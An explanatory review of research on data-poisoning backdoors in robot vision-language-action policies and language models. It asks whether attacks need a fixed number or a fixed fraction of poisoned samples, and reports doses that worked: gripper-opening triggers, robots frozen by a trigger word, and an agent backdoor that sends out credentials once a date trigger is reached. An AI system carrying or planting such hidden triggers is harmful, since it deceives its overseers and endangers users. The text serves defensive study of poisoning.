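# How many poisoned demonstrations it takes to compromise a robot policy trained on large mixtures

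## How robot policies learn from pooled demonstrations, and how poisoning works

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A robot policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs the robot's next movements. It learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task while a person controls it. Laboratories, companies and hobbyists increasingly pool their recordings, and anyone who can add to a pool can add recordings that teach the policy a hidden malicious behaviour. How many poisoned recordings an attacker needs is an open question. The number may be a fixed share of the pool, or it may stay roughly constant however large the pool becomes.

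### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task, often with a hand controller, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commanded movement at every instant. Each complete recording, with a written instruction such as "put the cup on the tray", is an episode, and each instant in it is a frame. For a single arm, the action in a frame is commonly seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

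Training cuts each episode into small samples. *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of robot policies that fail on cue, describes the usual sample as an image, the instruction, and an action chunk, which is the short run of consecutive actions recorded after that image. The network predicts the chunk, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Predicting several actions at once makes the motion smoother and lets the robot run the network less often. The chunks overlap, so a single episode yields many samples. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on 432 episodes totaling 52,970 frames, with a chunk length of eight. That is about 123 frames, and so roughly a hundred training samples, per episode.

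Training does not check whether a recorded action was good. The error is smallest when the policy reproduces the recording, whatever it contains. A curator also has no single correct movement to compare the recording against, because many different movements complete the same task. An arm that takes an odd route to the tray may just have had a clumsy operator, so a bad demonstration is harder to identify than a photograph of a cat labeled "dog".

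The policies discussed here are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes modern VLAs as having an image encoder, a language model that combines the images with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into movement. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet, and then on robot demonstrations. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common third stage, in which the user fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further, on recordings from the place where the robot will work. Poisoned episodes can enter during the developer's training on robot demonstrations or during the user's fine-tuning.

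Robots differ in their arms, grippers, cameras and action formats, and researchers call each robot body an embodiment. A mixture is a training set pooled from many datasets, often from several embodiments, with a chosen sampling rate for each dataset. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection, holds roughly a million demonstrations from 22 embodiments. The attack experiments use far smaller datasets, and many run in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each and fifty demonstrations per task, or 500 per suite.

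### Poison, trigger and backdoor

Suppose a thousand clean episodes show an arm putting cups on a tray. An attacker adds ten more in which the instruction contains the word "promptly" and the arm never moves. The training program treats all 1,010 alike. The policy learns to move cups when the instruction lacks the word, but because the arm stands still in every episode that includes it, a policy that fits its data closely will also stand still when given an instruction with "promptly" in it.

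Adding the ten episodes is called poisoning. The word is the trigger, and the freezing, which happens only when the word is present, is the backdoor. The poison count is ten, and the poison fraction is 10/1,010, a little under 1%. Experimenters have also triggered backdoors with an object on the table, a mark in the camera image and, in the case of Guo and colleagues, the arm's starting posture.

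If the cup reaches the tray in 94 of 100 runs without the trigger word, the policy's clean success rate is 94%. If the arm freezes in 88 of 100 runs with the word, the attack success rate is 88%. The attacker wants both rates to be high, because an owner will discard a policy that often drops cups, but ordinary testing will not reveal one that fails only when it receives the trigger word. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) expresses these goals as two inequalities, one keeping errors on ordinary inputs below a tolerance and the other requiring the attacker's behaviour to appear on triggered inputs at or above a minimum rate.

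Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines the attacker's effect in its own way. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot runs, illustrates three such effects on a single task, putting alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. One backdoor makes the robot move away from the objects, another makes it pick up and carry a box of toxic material instead, and a third makes the gripper open mid-task. Each counts as a successful attack in its own study, though they require very different behavior from the policy. Xu and colleagues, whose backdoor opens the gripper, require only that it open within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance.

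Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, distinguish how often a robot fails its instructed task from how often it completes the attacker's task, which they call the target success rate. An attack's reported success can depend heavily on which rate is used. In one of their LIBERO tests of Zhou, Xiao and colleagues' method, the triggered robot failed its instructed task in 94.2% of runs but completed the attacker's in only 35.6%.

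Failure makes a poor yardstick for a further reason: unpoisoned policies fail too. Huang and colleagues ran a clean version of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, in scenes that contained the trigger object, and it failed the instructed task in 32.3% of runs on average and in 56% on the suite of long tasks. *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack on VLAs, corrects for this with a formula:

attack success rate = min(1, (1 − T/T₀) × C/C₀)

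Here T is the poisoned policy's success rate at the instructed task with the trigger present, and C is its success rate without the trigger. T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for an unpoisoned policy. The first factor rises as the trigger causes more failures, and the second falls if poisoning has reduced success without the trigger, so a policy that fails at everything with or without the trigger scores zero. In one suite the poisoned policy completed 95.0% of tasks without the trigger and none with it, while the clean policy completed 96.7% without the trigger. The formula therefore gives 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

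### Two attackers whose results do not mix

What the attacker controls matters at least as much as the amount of poisoned data. A data-only attacker can only contribute episodes. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset online for others to train on, with no influence over the training and no knowledge of the model. Xu and colleagues set similar limits, as do Guo and colleagues, who let the attacker practice on a substitute model. Their attack is still data-only because the victim chooses and trains the real model.

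A training-control attacker runs the training or supplies the finished weights. *BadVLA* assumes that a user pays an outside company to train the model, and that the company can alter the error measure and the optimisation as well as the data. Huang and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker carries out the fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor in a base model before releasing it. Users then fine-tune that model on their own clean recordings. On LIBERO, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time after that fine-tuning, calculated with the same formula as in *BadVLA*. The users' data contained no poisoned demonstrations, so measuring the number or fraction of them in that data could not have revealed the backdoor.

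Huang and colleagues provide the most direct measure of how much an attacker gains from access to the model and its training, beyond the ability to poison data. They fixed the poison fraction at 1% and compared their own method, which adjusts the trigger to the model and changes how training handles poisoned samples, with two earlier attacks that rely on ordinary training over the mixed data. Averaged over four VLAs and the four LIBERO suites, their method reached a target success rate of 78.2%, while the better of the two earlier attacks reached 15.5%. All the methods started from the same trigger object, target movements and sampling procedure, so most of that difference comes from the attacker's access to the model and its training. An average of the two success rates would therefore not describe either kind of attack.

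Comparisons can also understate what poisoned data alone can do. *BadVLA* reports a score of zero on every suite for its data-only baseline, and scores above 90% for the attack with training control. But the baseline's policies completed no tasks even without the trigger. The baseline had paired its triggered images with random actions, and its zero score seems to reflect a broken policy rather than a limit on what contributed data can do. Xu and colleagues later scored above 98% with data alone, though for the narrower aim of opening the gripper.

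The data-only attacker is the relevant threat to a pool of contributed recordings. Only for that attacker does the effort of an attack depend mainly on the number of poisoned episodes.

### The scaling exponent

Let N be the number of clean episodes in the pool. Let k be the poison count that a data-only attacker needs to reach some fixed attack success rate, say 90%, without a noticeable loss of clean success. The question of count against fraction is then how k grows with N, and a power law is the simplest way to write it:

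k = c · Nᵃ

The constant c depends on the trigger, the intended effect, the model and the training settings. Ten times as much clean data multiplies the required count k by 10ᵃ, where a is the scaling exponent. The attacker needs a constant fraction of the pool if a = 1, because k is then proportional to N, and a constant number of poisoned episodes if a = 0, because k then doesn't depend on N. For values in between, k grows more slowly than the pool. At a = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much clean data requires ten times as many poisoned episodes.

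The table applies these three values to an invented case in which ten poisoned episodes are enough for a pool of a thousand. Each cell shows how many poisoned episodes are needed and, in brackets, the approximate poison fraction.

| Clean episodes | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 32 (0.3%) | 100 (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10 (0.01%) | 100 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
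| 1,000,000 | 10 (0.001%) | 316 (0.03%) | 10,000 (1%) |

If a is 1, a larger pool is harder to poison. One contributor can record ten episodes in an afternoon, but ten thousand would take an organisation, and somebody would probably notice them arriving. If a is 0, enlarging the pool shrinks the attacker's share without making the attack any harder. It may even make the attack easier, because a larger pool usually draws on more contributors and so gives attackers more ways in. In that case, a shrinking poison fraction would not mean that the pool is safer.

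The question comes from research on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well across training sets that differed more than twentyfold in size, so *a* is close to 0 in the notation above. Earlier work on pretraining poisoning had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which makes larger models look safer.

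Robots may not follow the same rule. In the cup example, *a* could be near 0 because the word "promptly" occurs in no clean episode, so another million clean episodes would add nothing that directly contradicts the poisoned ones. But the clean episodes show the same cup and tray, and each one strengthens the policy's tendency to reach for the cup when both are in view. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this interference. During ordinary mixed training at a 1% dose, the parameter changes that reduced error on clean samples and those that reduced it on poisoned samples pointed in opposing directions in 68% of their comparisons. This finding comes from one model on one LIBERO suite and does not show whether the interference grows with *N*, but it does give a reason why *a* could be above 0.

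Estimating *a* requires pools of different sizes. Huang and colleagues also varied the poison fraction within one LIBERO suite, which shows how attack success rises with dose at a single pool size N. At a fixed N, the poison count and fraction rise together, so the results fit equally well whether an attack needs a constant count or a constant fraction of poisoned demonstrations.

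## What language-model experiments show about count and fraction

Earlier work, such as *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. That paper showed that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns language, is enough to plant backdoors for several malicious purposes. Its models all trained on the same amount of text, whatever their size. For the biggest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.1% of the text would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

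Much smaller amounts of poisoned data had already worked in fine-tuning. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make the text model T5 treat phrases chosen by the attacker as negative. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are easier to poison. But according to Souly and colleagues, the earlier work on fine-tuning had not examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it could not settle whether success depends on the count or the fraction of poisoned examples.

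### Pretraining at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

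The attack used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, every model finished with an increase of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed.

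The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard pool for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the pool for the largest. If the attack's success depended on the fraction of poisoned text, the 13-billion-parameter model, which trains on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, would have needed roughly 2,200 to 5,400 documents.

The three doses are coarse, so on their own they rule out only scaling exponents above about 0.24. The true requirement could have risen from just above 100 poisoned documents in the smallest pool to close to 250 in the largest, an increase of 2.5 times over a 43-fold range of data. The timing of learning suggests a lower exponent. In all the 500-document runs, the backdoor appeared after the model had read about the same number of poisoned documents.

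Model size grew along with the pool, which complicates the comparison. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and this could have offset some of the dilution by the extra clean text. The attack also worked about equally well when model size was fixed and the amount of training data was half or double the standard, but those runs cover only a fourfold range. The pretraining results are therefore strong evidence about models and pools that grow together, and weaker evidence about a pool that grows a hundredfold while the model stays the same size.

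### How the poison is spread through training

To test other conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family with published intermediate checkpoints. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied how many training batches contained poison and how much of each such batch was poisoned, which gave overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Runs with lower poison rates trained on far more clean text before reaching the same number, but this made little difference.

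The attack required more poisoned samples in total when they were packed more densely into batches. A network updates its parameters once per batch, so fifty poisoned samples in a single batch contribute to one update, while the same fifty spread over fifty batches contribute to fifty. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test this directly. They expect dense batches to be rare in a real attack on a large corpus. These findings are harder to apply to robot training, which commonly draws the same frames repeatedly.

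They also took checkpoints from early, midway and near the end of Pythia's original training and trained each one on consecutive fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment). Four batches were enough at every checkpoint, although the latest had trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest.

Clean text that comes after the poison has a larger effect. Attack success declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data alone. The rate of decline differed between ways of mixing in the poison, though all of them had brought success to nearly 100%. With only three cases, the team would not claim a pattern. The clean training also made the backdoor harder to set off by accident, which benefits the attacker. Right after poisoning, some models also switched language on phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further clean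 training soon corrected this.

### Fine-tuning, and which clean data grew

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of clean data at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The datasets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model saw each one once. Again, attack success depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. In one run with 100 poisoned samples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent.

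The make-up of the clean data limits what this result can show. Each dataset contained harmless instructions with normal answers, poisoned samples (harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer), and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger and with a refusal. A dataset of 100,000 examples with 50 poisoned samples therefore had 50 refusals and 99,900 harmless instructions. Poisoned samples made up half of the harmful requests at every dataset size, and the clean data added in larger datasets was mostly unrelated to the situation in which the backdoor was supposed to act.

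The Llama experiment shows that unrelated examples do not dilute a backdoor much. It does not show what would happen if the number of refusals grew from 50 to 50,000. In a robot dataset, the harmless instructions correspond to episodes of other tasks, and the refusals correspond to clean episodes of the task the attacker wants to hijack, with the same objects in view. A large dataset may contain many episodes of both kinds.

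An experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo partly fills this gap. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. They made the poisoned examples from the same kind of English question-and-answer pairs that they used as clean data, so here the related clean data did grow, from about 1,000 to about 100,000 examples. At all three dataset sizes, the attack passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. This is the better evidence for pools full of clean demonstrations of the attacked task. But none of the clean questions contained the trigger, and switching to German is easy for a model that already knows the language.

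The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of sixteen raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The team repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their fraction, though GPT-3.5-turbo needed more of them than Llama. The team could not explain this difference because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains models.

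Souly and colleagues then searched by computer for simple formulas that reproduce these success rates. With *n* for the size of the dataset and *k* for the poison count, the formula for Llama is

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ)

As *k* rises, 0.86ᵏ shrinks towards zero and *n* has less and less effect. Solving for *k* shows that the count needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log *n*. For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000, a scaling exponent of about 0.02 over that range. Under the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ), a hundredfold larger dataset requires about 17% more poisoned samples, an exponent of about 0.03. The fitted formula for Pythia does not depend on dataset size.

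These formulas deserve only limited trust. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, many expressions fit the same points, and the result depends on which mathematical operations the search may use. The Llama formula cannot give a success rate above 86%, although the run described above reached 96%. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula, with its coefficients as printed, predicts that 80% success takes 32 to 37 poisoned samples, fewer than the measured 50 to 90. The finding that the required dose grows only weakly with *n* is probably reliable within the tested range, but extending it to pools of billions would be a guess.

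### The constant differs from one behaviour to another

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay constant as the pool grows and still be large. Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones, such as an agent taking malicious actions in particular circumstances, need more poison. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with a language-model agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. The agent behaves normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then starts adding a command that sends out the user's credentials. Each poisoned conversation had a clean counterpart that differed only in the date and the extra command.

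Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even with the smallest clean set, where 750 would have been 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poison fraction. This supports a count over a fraction, but the clean data varied only fourfold. If the required count grew as the clean data raised to the power 0.2, it would rise by only a third over that range, and chance variation could easily hide that. In one setting, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

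The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker on a small dataset therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but not so many that it fires on ordinary requests often enough to be noticed. A larger dataset raises this upper limit and, if the number needed to install the backdoor is constant, leaves the lower limit unchanged.

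Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, an attack's success depends considerably on luck and on which examples are chosen. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that users train on top of an existing model. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on average. The average rose from 46% with 18 examples to 69% with 22, but varied widely between random selections of the same size. The success rate reliably passed 90% only with 23 and 24 examples, the top of the tested range. The runs used a single dataset, so they show how steeply success rises but cannot separate the effect of count from that of fraction.

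More complicated triggers raise the count sharply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses a trigger of up to ten text strings that must all appear together, and gives the models between 30 and 10,000 training samples. With nine strings, some runs had not learned the rule to the required accuracy after 10,000 samples, and with ten strings most had not. Counts in these studies therefore run from a couple of dozen to more than ten thousand. The studies also differ in models, learning rates and measures of success, so the trigger or the behaviour cannot account for all of that spread. The figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues comes from one backdoor and is not a general safety threshold.

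### Why more clean data might not raise the count

Souly and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that larger models learn more from each example, and this could offset a modest dilution of the poison in their larger training sets. That explanation cannot account for the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same and the data grew a hundredfold.

Another explanation is the one behind the word "promptly" in the cup example: clean data that never contains the trigger does not contradict the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give this idea a mathematical form, although they built their model to explain something stranger, namely clean data that makes a backdoor stronger. They describe each training example by two features, the kind of task and the trigger. Poisoned examples have both features and show the attacker's behaviour, or trait.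 Clean examples have only the task and do not show it. A penalty on changes to the model keeps it close to its starting point. The fraction *L* of the trait that the model then shows, on prompts that contain the trigger but not the training task, is

L = 1 / (1 + C/k + C/(A + qN))

*k* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The penalty has the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the trait, *C* with only the trigger and *A* with only the task.

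As *N* grows, the last term vanishes and *L* approaches 1/(1 + C/k), so the model shows half of the trait when *k* equals *C*, however large the pool becomes. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use (C = 1,500, A = 50) and perfectly matched clean data, the required count falls from about 2,950 with 3,000 clean examples to 1,760 with 10,000 and 1,520 with 100,000. In this model the attacker only has to overcome a fixed resistance to change, and clean examples don't add to it because they lack the trigger.

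The conclusion depends on the resistance staying fixed. If the penalty instead keeps the same weight relative to the average error over the pool, its equivalent in imaginary examples grows in proportion to the pool, so *C* grows with *N* and the attacker needs a constant fraction. Which version better describes a real training run depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training. Clarke and colleagues treat their model as a simplified hypothesis and say that it does not account for the optimiser or for very small batches.

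In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, all for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German, even when it trained for as many steps as a copy that also saw 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction. The copy trained on both sets answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The effect disappeared when general instruction data replaced all the clean lists.

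Unlike a robot recording with malicious movements, most of these poisoned examples do not show the attacker's behaviour openly. The closest parallel to the robot case in the same work is a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, falsely labelled 7. The classifier almost always answered 7 on patched digits from these classes, with or without clean training data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised the rate of false 7s on patched digits from classes the attacker had never poisoned, from 9.8% to 60.5%. So clean data may have little effect on a backdoor in the situation where the attacker planted it, and may help it spread to new ones.

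Clarke and colleagues also found that the attacker's advantage has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor only once there were about 500 poisoned lists. Once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the effect again. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore stay constant over one range of pool sizes but change beyond it.

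Their review of earlier work includes cases where clean data weakens poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human ratings that developers use to train a chat model's behaviour. Below about 5% poison, they could not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of harmful request. This percentage alone leaves it unclear whether a larger set of ratings would have needed more poisoned ones.

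*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a theory of how the poison fraction relates to the strength of the trigger, meaning how far the trigger shifts an input away from normal. It gives an exact solution for a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features of the input, cutting the poison fraction to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can adapt its features to the data, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Trained models closely matched both predictions in experiments on synthetic data and three image collections.

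The theory that Seddik and Seddik present as a mechanism for the constant count explains only part of it. In their theory, poisoning depends on the poison fraction times the fourth power of the trigger strength. With a fixed trigger, that product stays constant only if the fraction does, so the required count grows in proportion to the pool, a scaling exponent of 1. An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned samples would have to strengthen the trigger slowly as the pool grows, which Souly and colleagues did not do. The theory does explain why estimates based on simpler models overstate how hard it is to poison a large pool.

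Damage to a model's ordinary performance, by contrast, does seem to depend on the fraction of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining text at random, without a trigger, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase followed a power law in the poison fraction, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. On this evidence, a fixed number of corrupted documents would do less harm as the pool grows. This also helps explain how a backdoor stays hidden in a large pool, since the general damage shrinks while the trigger keeps working.

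### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their pretraining backdoors before any post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. They list realistic post-training among the things they did not test, but their small trials suggest that it can remove a backdoor. They took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With 100 or more such examples, attack success fell below 30%. On Pythia, the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the extra training directly targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted.

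Other results are mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived later fine-tuning, while one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they inserted the backdoors after pretraining. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of poisoned fine-tuning, reports that earlier work had seen pretraining backdoors survive at poison rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

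*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closest to a realistic training sequence. It covers three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, followed by clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning for command-line work. The backdoors survived the post-training. Because all three models were pretrained on the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether survival depends on the count or the fraction of poisoned documents.

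## How few poisoned episodes stop a robot or force one wrong action

The smallest numbers of poisoned episodes in the robot literature come from attacks that only make a triggered robot stop, miss its object or open its gripper. The policy needs to learn just one response, which can be much the same in every scene, so these attacks should take less data than making the robot complete a substitute task. Experimenters have produced such effects with between one and about twenty poisoned episodes, but in datasets of only about fifty to five hundred episodes.

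### Opening the gripper

In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the 432 episodes of LIBERO's spatial suite, which cover ten tasks. The attacker can alter only the training data. In the poisoned episodes, the recorded gripper command changes to "open" for a short stretch after the trigger appears, so the policy learns to drop whatever it is holding. They trained three models for each setting, with different random seeds, and ran each one for 200 simulated rollouts. In every rollout, the trigger came on once the robot had lifted the object past a set height.

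The poison rates ranged from 0.31% to 5%. The lowest rate works out to 1.3 of the 432 episodes, so one episode was poisoned, or two if the team rounded up. About half of the steps in a poisoned episode carry the poison, so one episode contributes roughly sixty poisoned frames out of 52,970. At this rate, a visual trigger made the policy open the gripper in 98.7% of triggered rollouts. At 5%, or about 22 episodes, it did so in 99.7%. At both rates, the policies kept at least 98.5% of the clean policy's success rate when no trigger was present.

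Chance openings do not explain these figures. In a separate test on a policy with a visual trigger, the gripper never opened at the decisive moment once the team removed the trigger from the scene. The backdoor also spread across tasks. The policy trained on one or two poisoned episodes dropped objects across the whole suite, although those episodes can come from at most two of the ten tasks. Policies with visual triggers also opened the gripper on a LIBERO suite they had not trained on, in 96.3% of the 134 rollouts in which the robot got far enough to lift something. The response probably transfers easily because "open" is the same command whatever the robot is carrying.

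Word triggers were far less reliable. Adding a word to the instruction worked every time at 5%, but the average success rate fell to 66.7% at 1.25% (about five episodes) and to 31.2% at 0.31%. The standard deviations over the three seeds were 57 and 53 points, close to the maximum possible. Spreads that large mean that at 1.25%, two of the three models had learned the backdoor almost perfectly and one had not learned it at all. At 0.31%, one model opened its gripper more than 90% of the time and the other two almost never did. At these doses, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, much as it did for some of the language-model agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained.

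The smallest dose of the word trigger that works in all three training runs is therefore between about five and 22 episodes in a set of 432. The experiment found no such threshold for the visual trigger, because the attack still worked at the lowest dose, a single episode. Only a larger clean set could have shown the visual attack failing for lack of poison.

More poison of the same kind might not fix the visual backdoor's sensitivity to the trigger's position. When Xu and colleagues moved the trigger to the centre of the image, where it had never appeared in training, success fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. On a real Franka arm, with an object on the table as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials at a poison rate of 4%. They think the cause is the same, because the object's position in the camera image shifts as the arm moves. The paper gives no episode total for this experiment,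 so the rate can't be converted into a count. The simulated attack worked almost every time at less than a tenth of that rate, so a dose that works in simulation may not be enough on hardware.

### Stopping the robot with a word

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, ran all their trials on hardware. They recorded 400 episodes of a low-cost arm picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a black square, and kept 320 for training. They first fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small open model with 450 million parameters, on the clean episodes for 100,000 steps. Starting from that model, they trained three separate models for another 40,000 steps, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the 320 clean ones. The poisoned episodes had an unusual trigger word in the instruction, and every action in them targeted the same fixed posture, with the aim that the word would make the robot go to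 that posture and stay there.

Each model went through 120 trials: 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word at the front, middle or end of it. A trial counted as a success if the brick reached the square within 30 seconds. With ordinary instructions, all three models succeeded about half the time, so the poison did no visible harm. With the trigger word, the model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded in 6.7% of trials, and the model trained with three never succeeded. The trigger also worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although it had appeared only at the front in training.

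Comparing 50% with 6.7% overstates the effect of the single poisoned episode. The unpoisoned model succeeded in only 27.8% of trials when its instruction contained the trigger word, and Bühler and Schutera suggest that it may not cope well with wordings unlike those in its training data. The unfamiliar word alone therefore accounts for about half of the apparent drop, and the fair comparison for the poisoned episode is between 27.8% and 6.7%, or 25 successes in 90 trials against six. Chance variation between trials would rarely produce such a gap, but the two models also came from separate training runs, and one run may have left its model more sensitive to unfamiliar words.

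A second measurement supports that doubt. Bühler and Schutera compared the joint angles each model predicted with those recorded in the 80 held-back episodes, and scaled the error so that 1 is the closest match in the experiment and 0 the worst. With ordinary instructions the models scored about 0.94. With the trigger word, the model trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94, while the model trained on three scored 0.17. The scale may hide smaller errors, because the fixed posture the attacker wanted is so far from any normal movement that it stretches the range. Even so, three poisoned episodes installed the intended backdoor in this experiment, whereas one had at most a disruptive effect, leaving a robot that moved more or less normally but usually failed.

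After zero successes in 90 trials, the triggered robot's true success rate could still be as high as about 3.3%. At a success rate of p, the chance of 90 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁹⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 3.3%. This bound assumes independent trials, but the trials came in nine groups that each shared an instruction and a word position, so the real bound is probably somewhat looser. Even so, it is far below the unpoisoned model's 27.8% success rate, and there is little doubt that this particular model had a working backdoor.

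The bound applies only to the one model that was trained, so it doesn't show whether three poisoned episodes would work again in a new training run. A dose that installs a backdoor in only one run in ten would still succeed in some single-run experiments. This is a practical concern, because about five poisoned episodes failed in one run out of three with the word triggers in *DropVLA*. Bühler and Schutera's shaded error bands don't measure this variation, because they show the spread over three instructions rather than over training runs.

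They acknowledge that they tested only one task, one arm, one model and one trigger word, and they leave open whether the low count holds for larger datasets. Their projection of about 230 poisoned episodes for a community collection of 22,900 assumes that the poisoned fraction stays constant.

### Making the arm miss

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that nudges the arm off course as it approaches an object. The backdoor exploits action chunks, which are sequences of planned movements that many policies carry out without consulting new camera images. If each movement is a change from the last position, small errors add up. An error of one millimetre per step becomes five centimetres over a chunk of fifty steps, enough to miss a cup. In the paper's tests, going from one action at a time to chunks of four raised the attack's success substantially, and longer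 chunks raised it a little more. The damage that a given number of poisoned episodes can do therefore depends partly on how the robot executes its actions.

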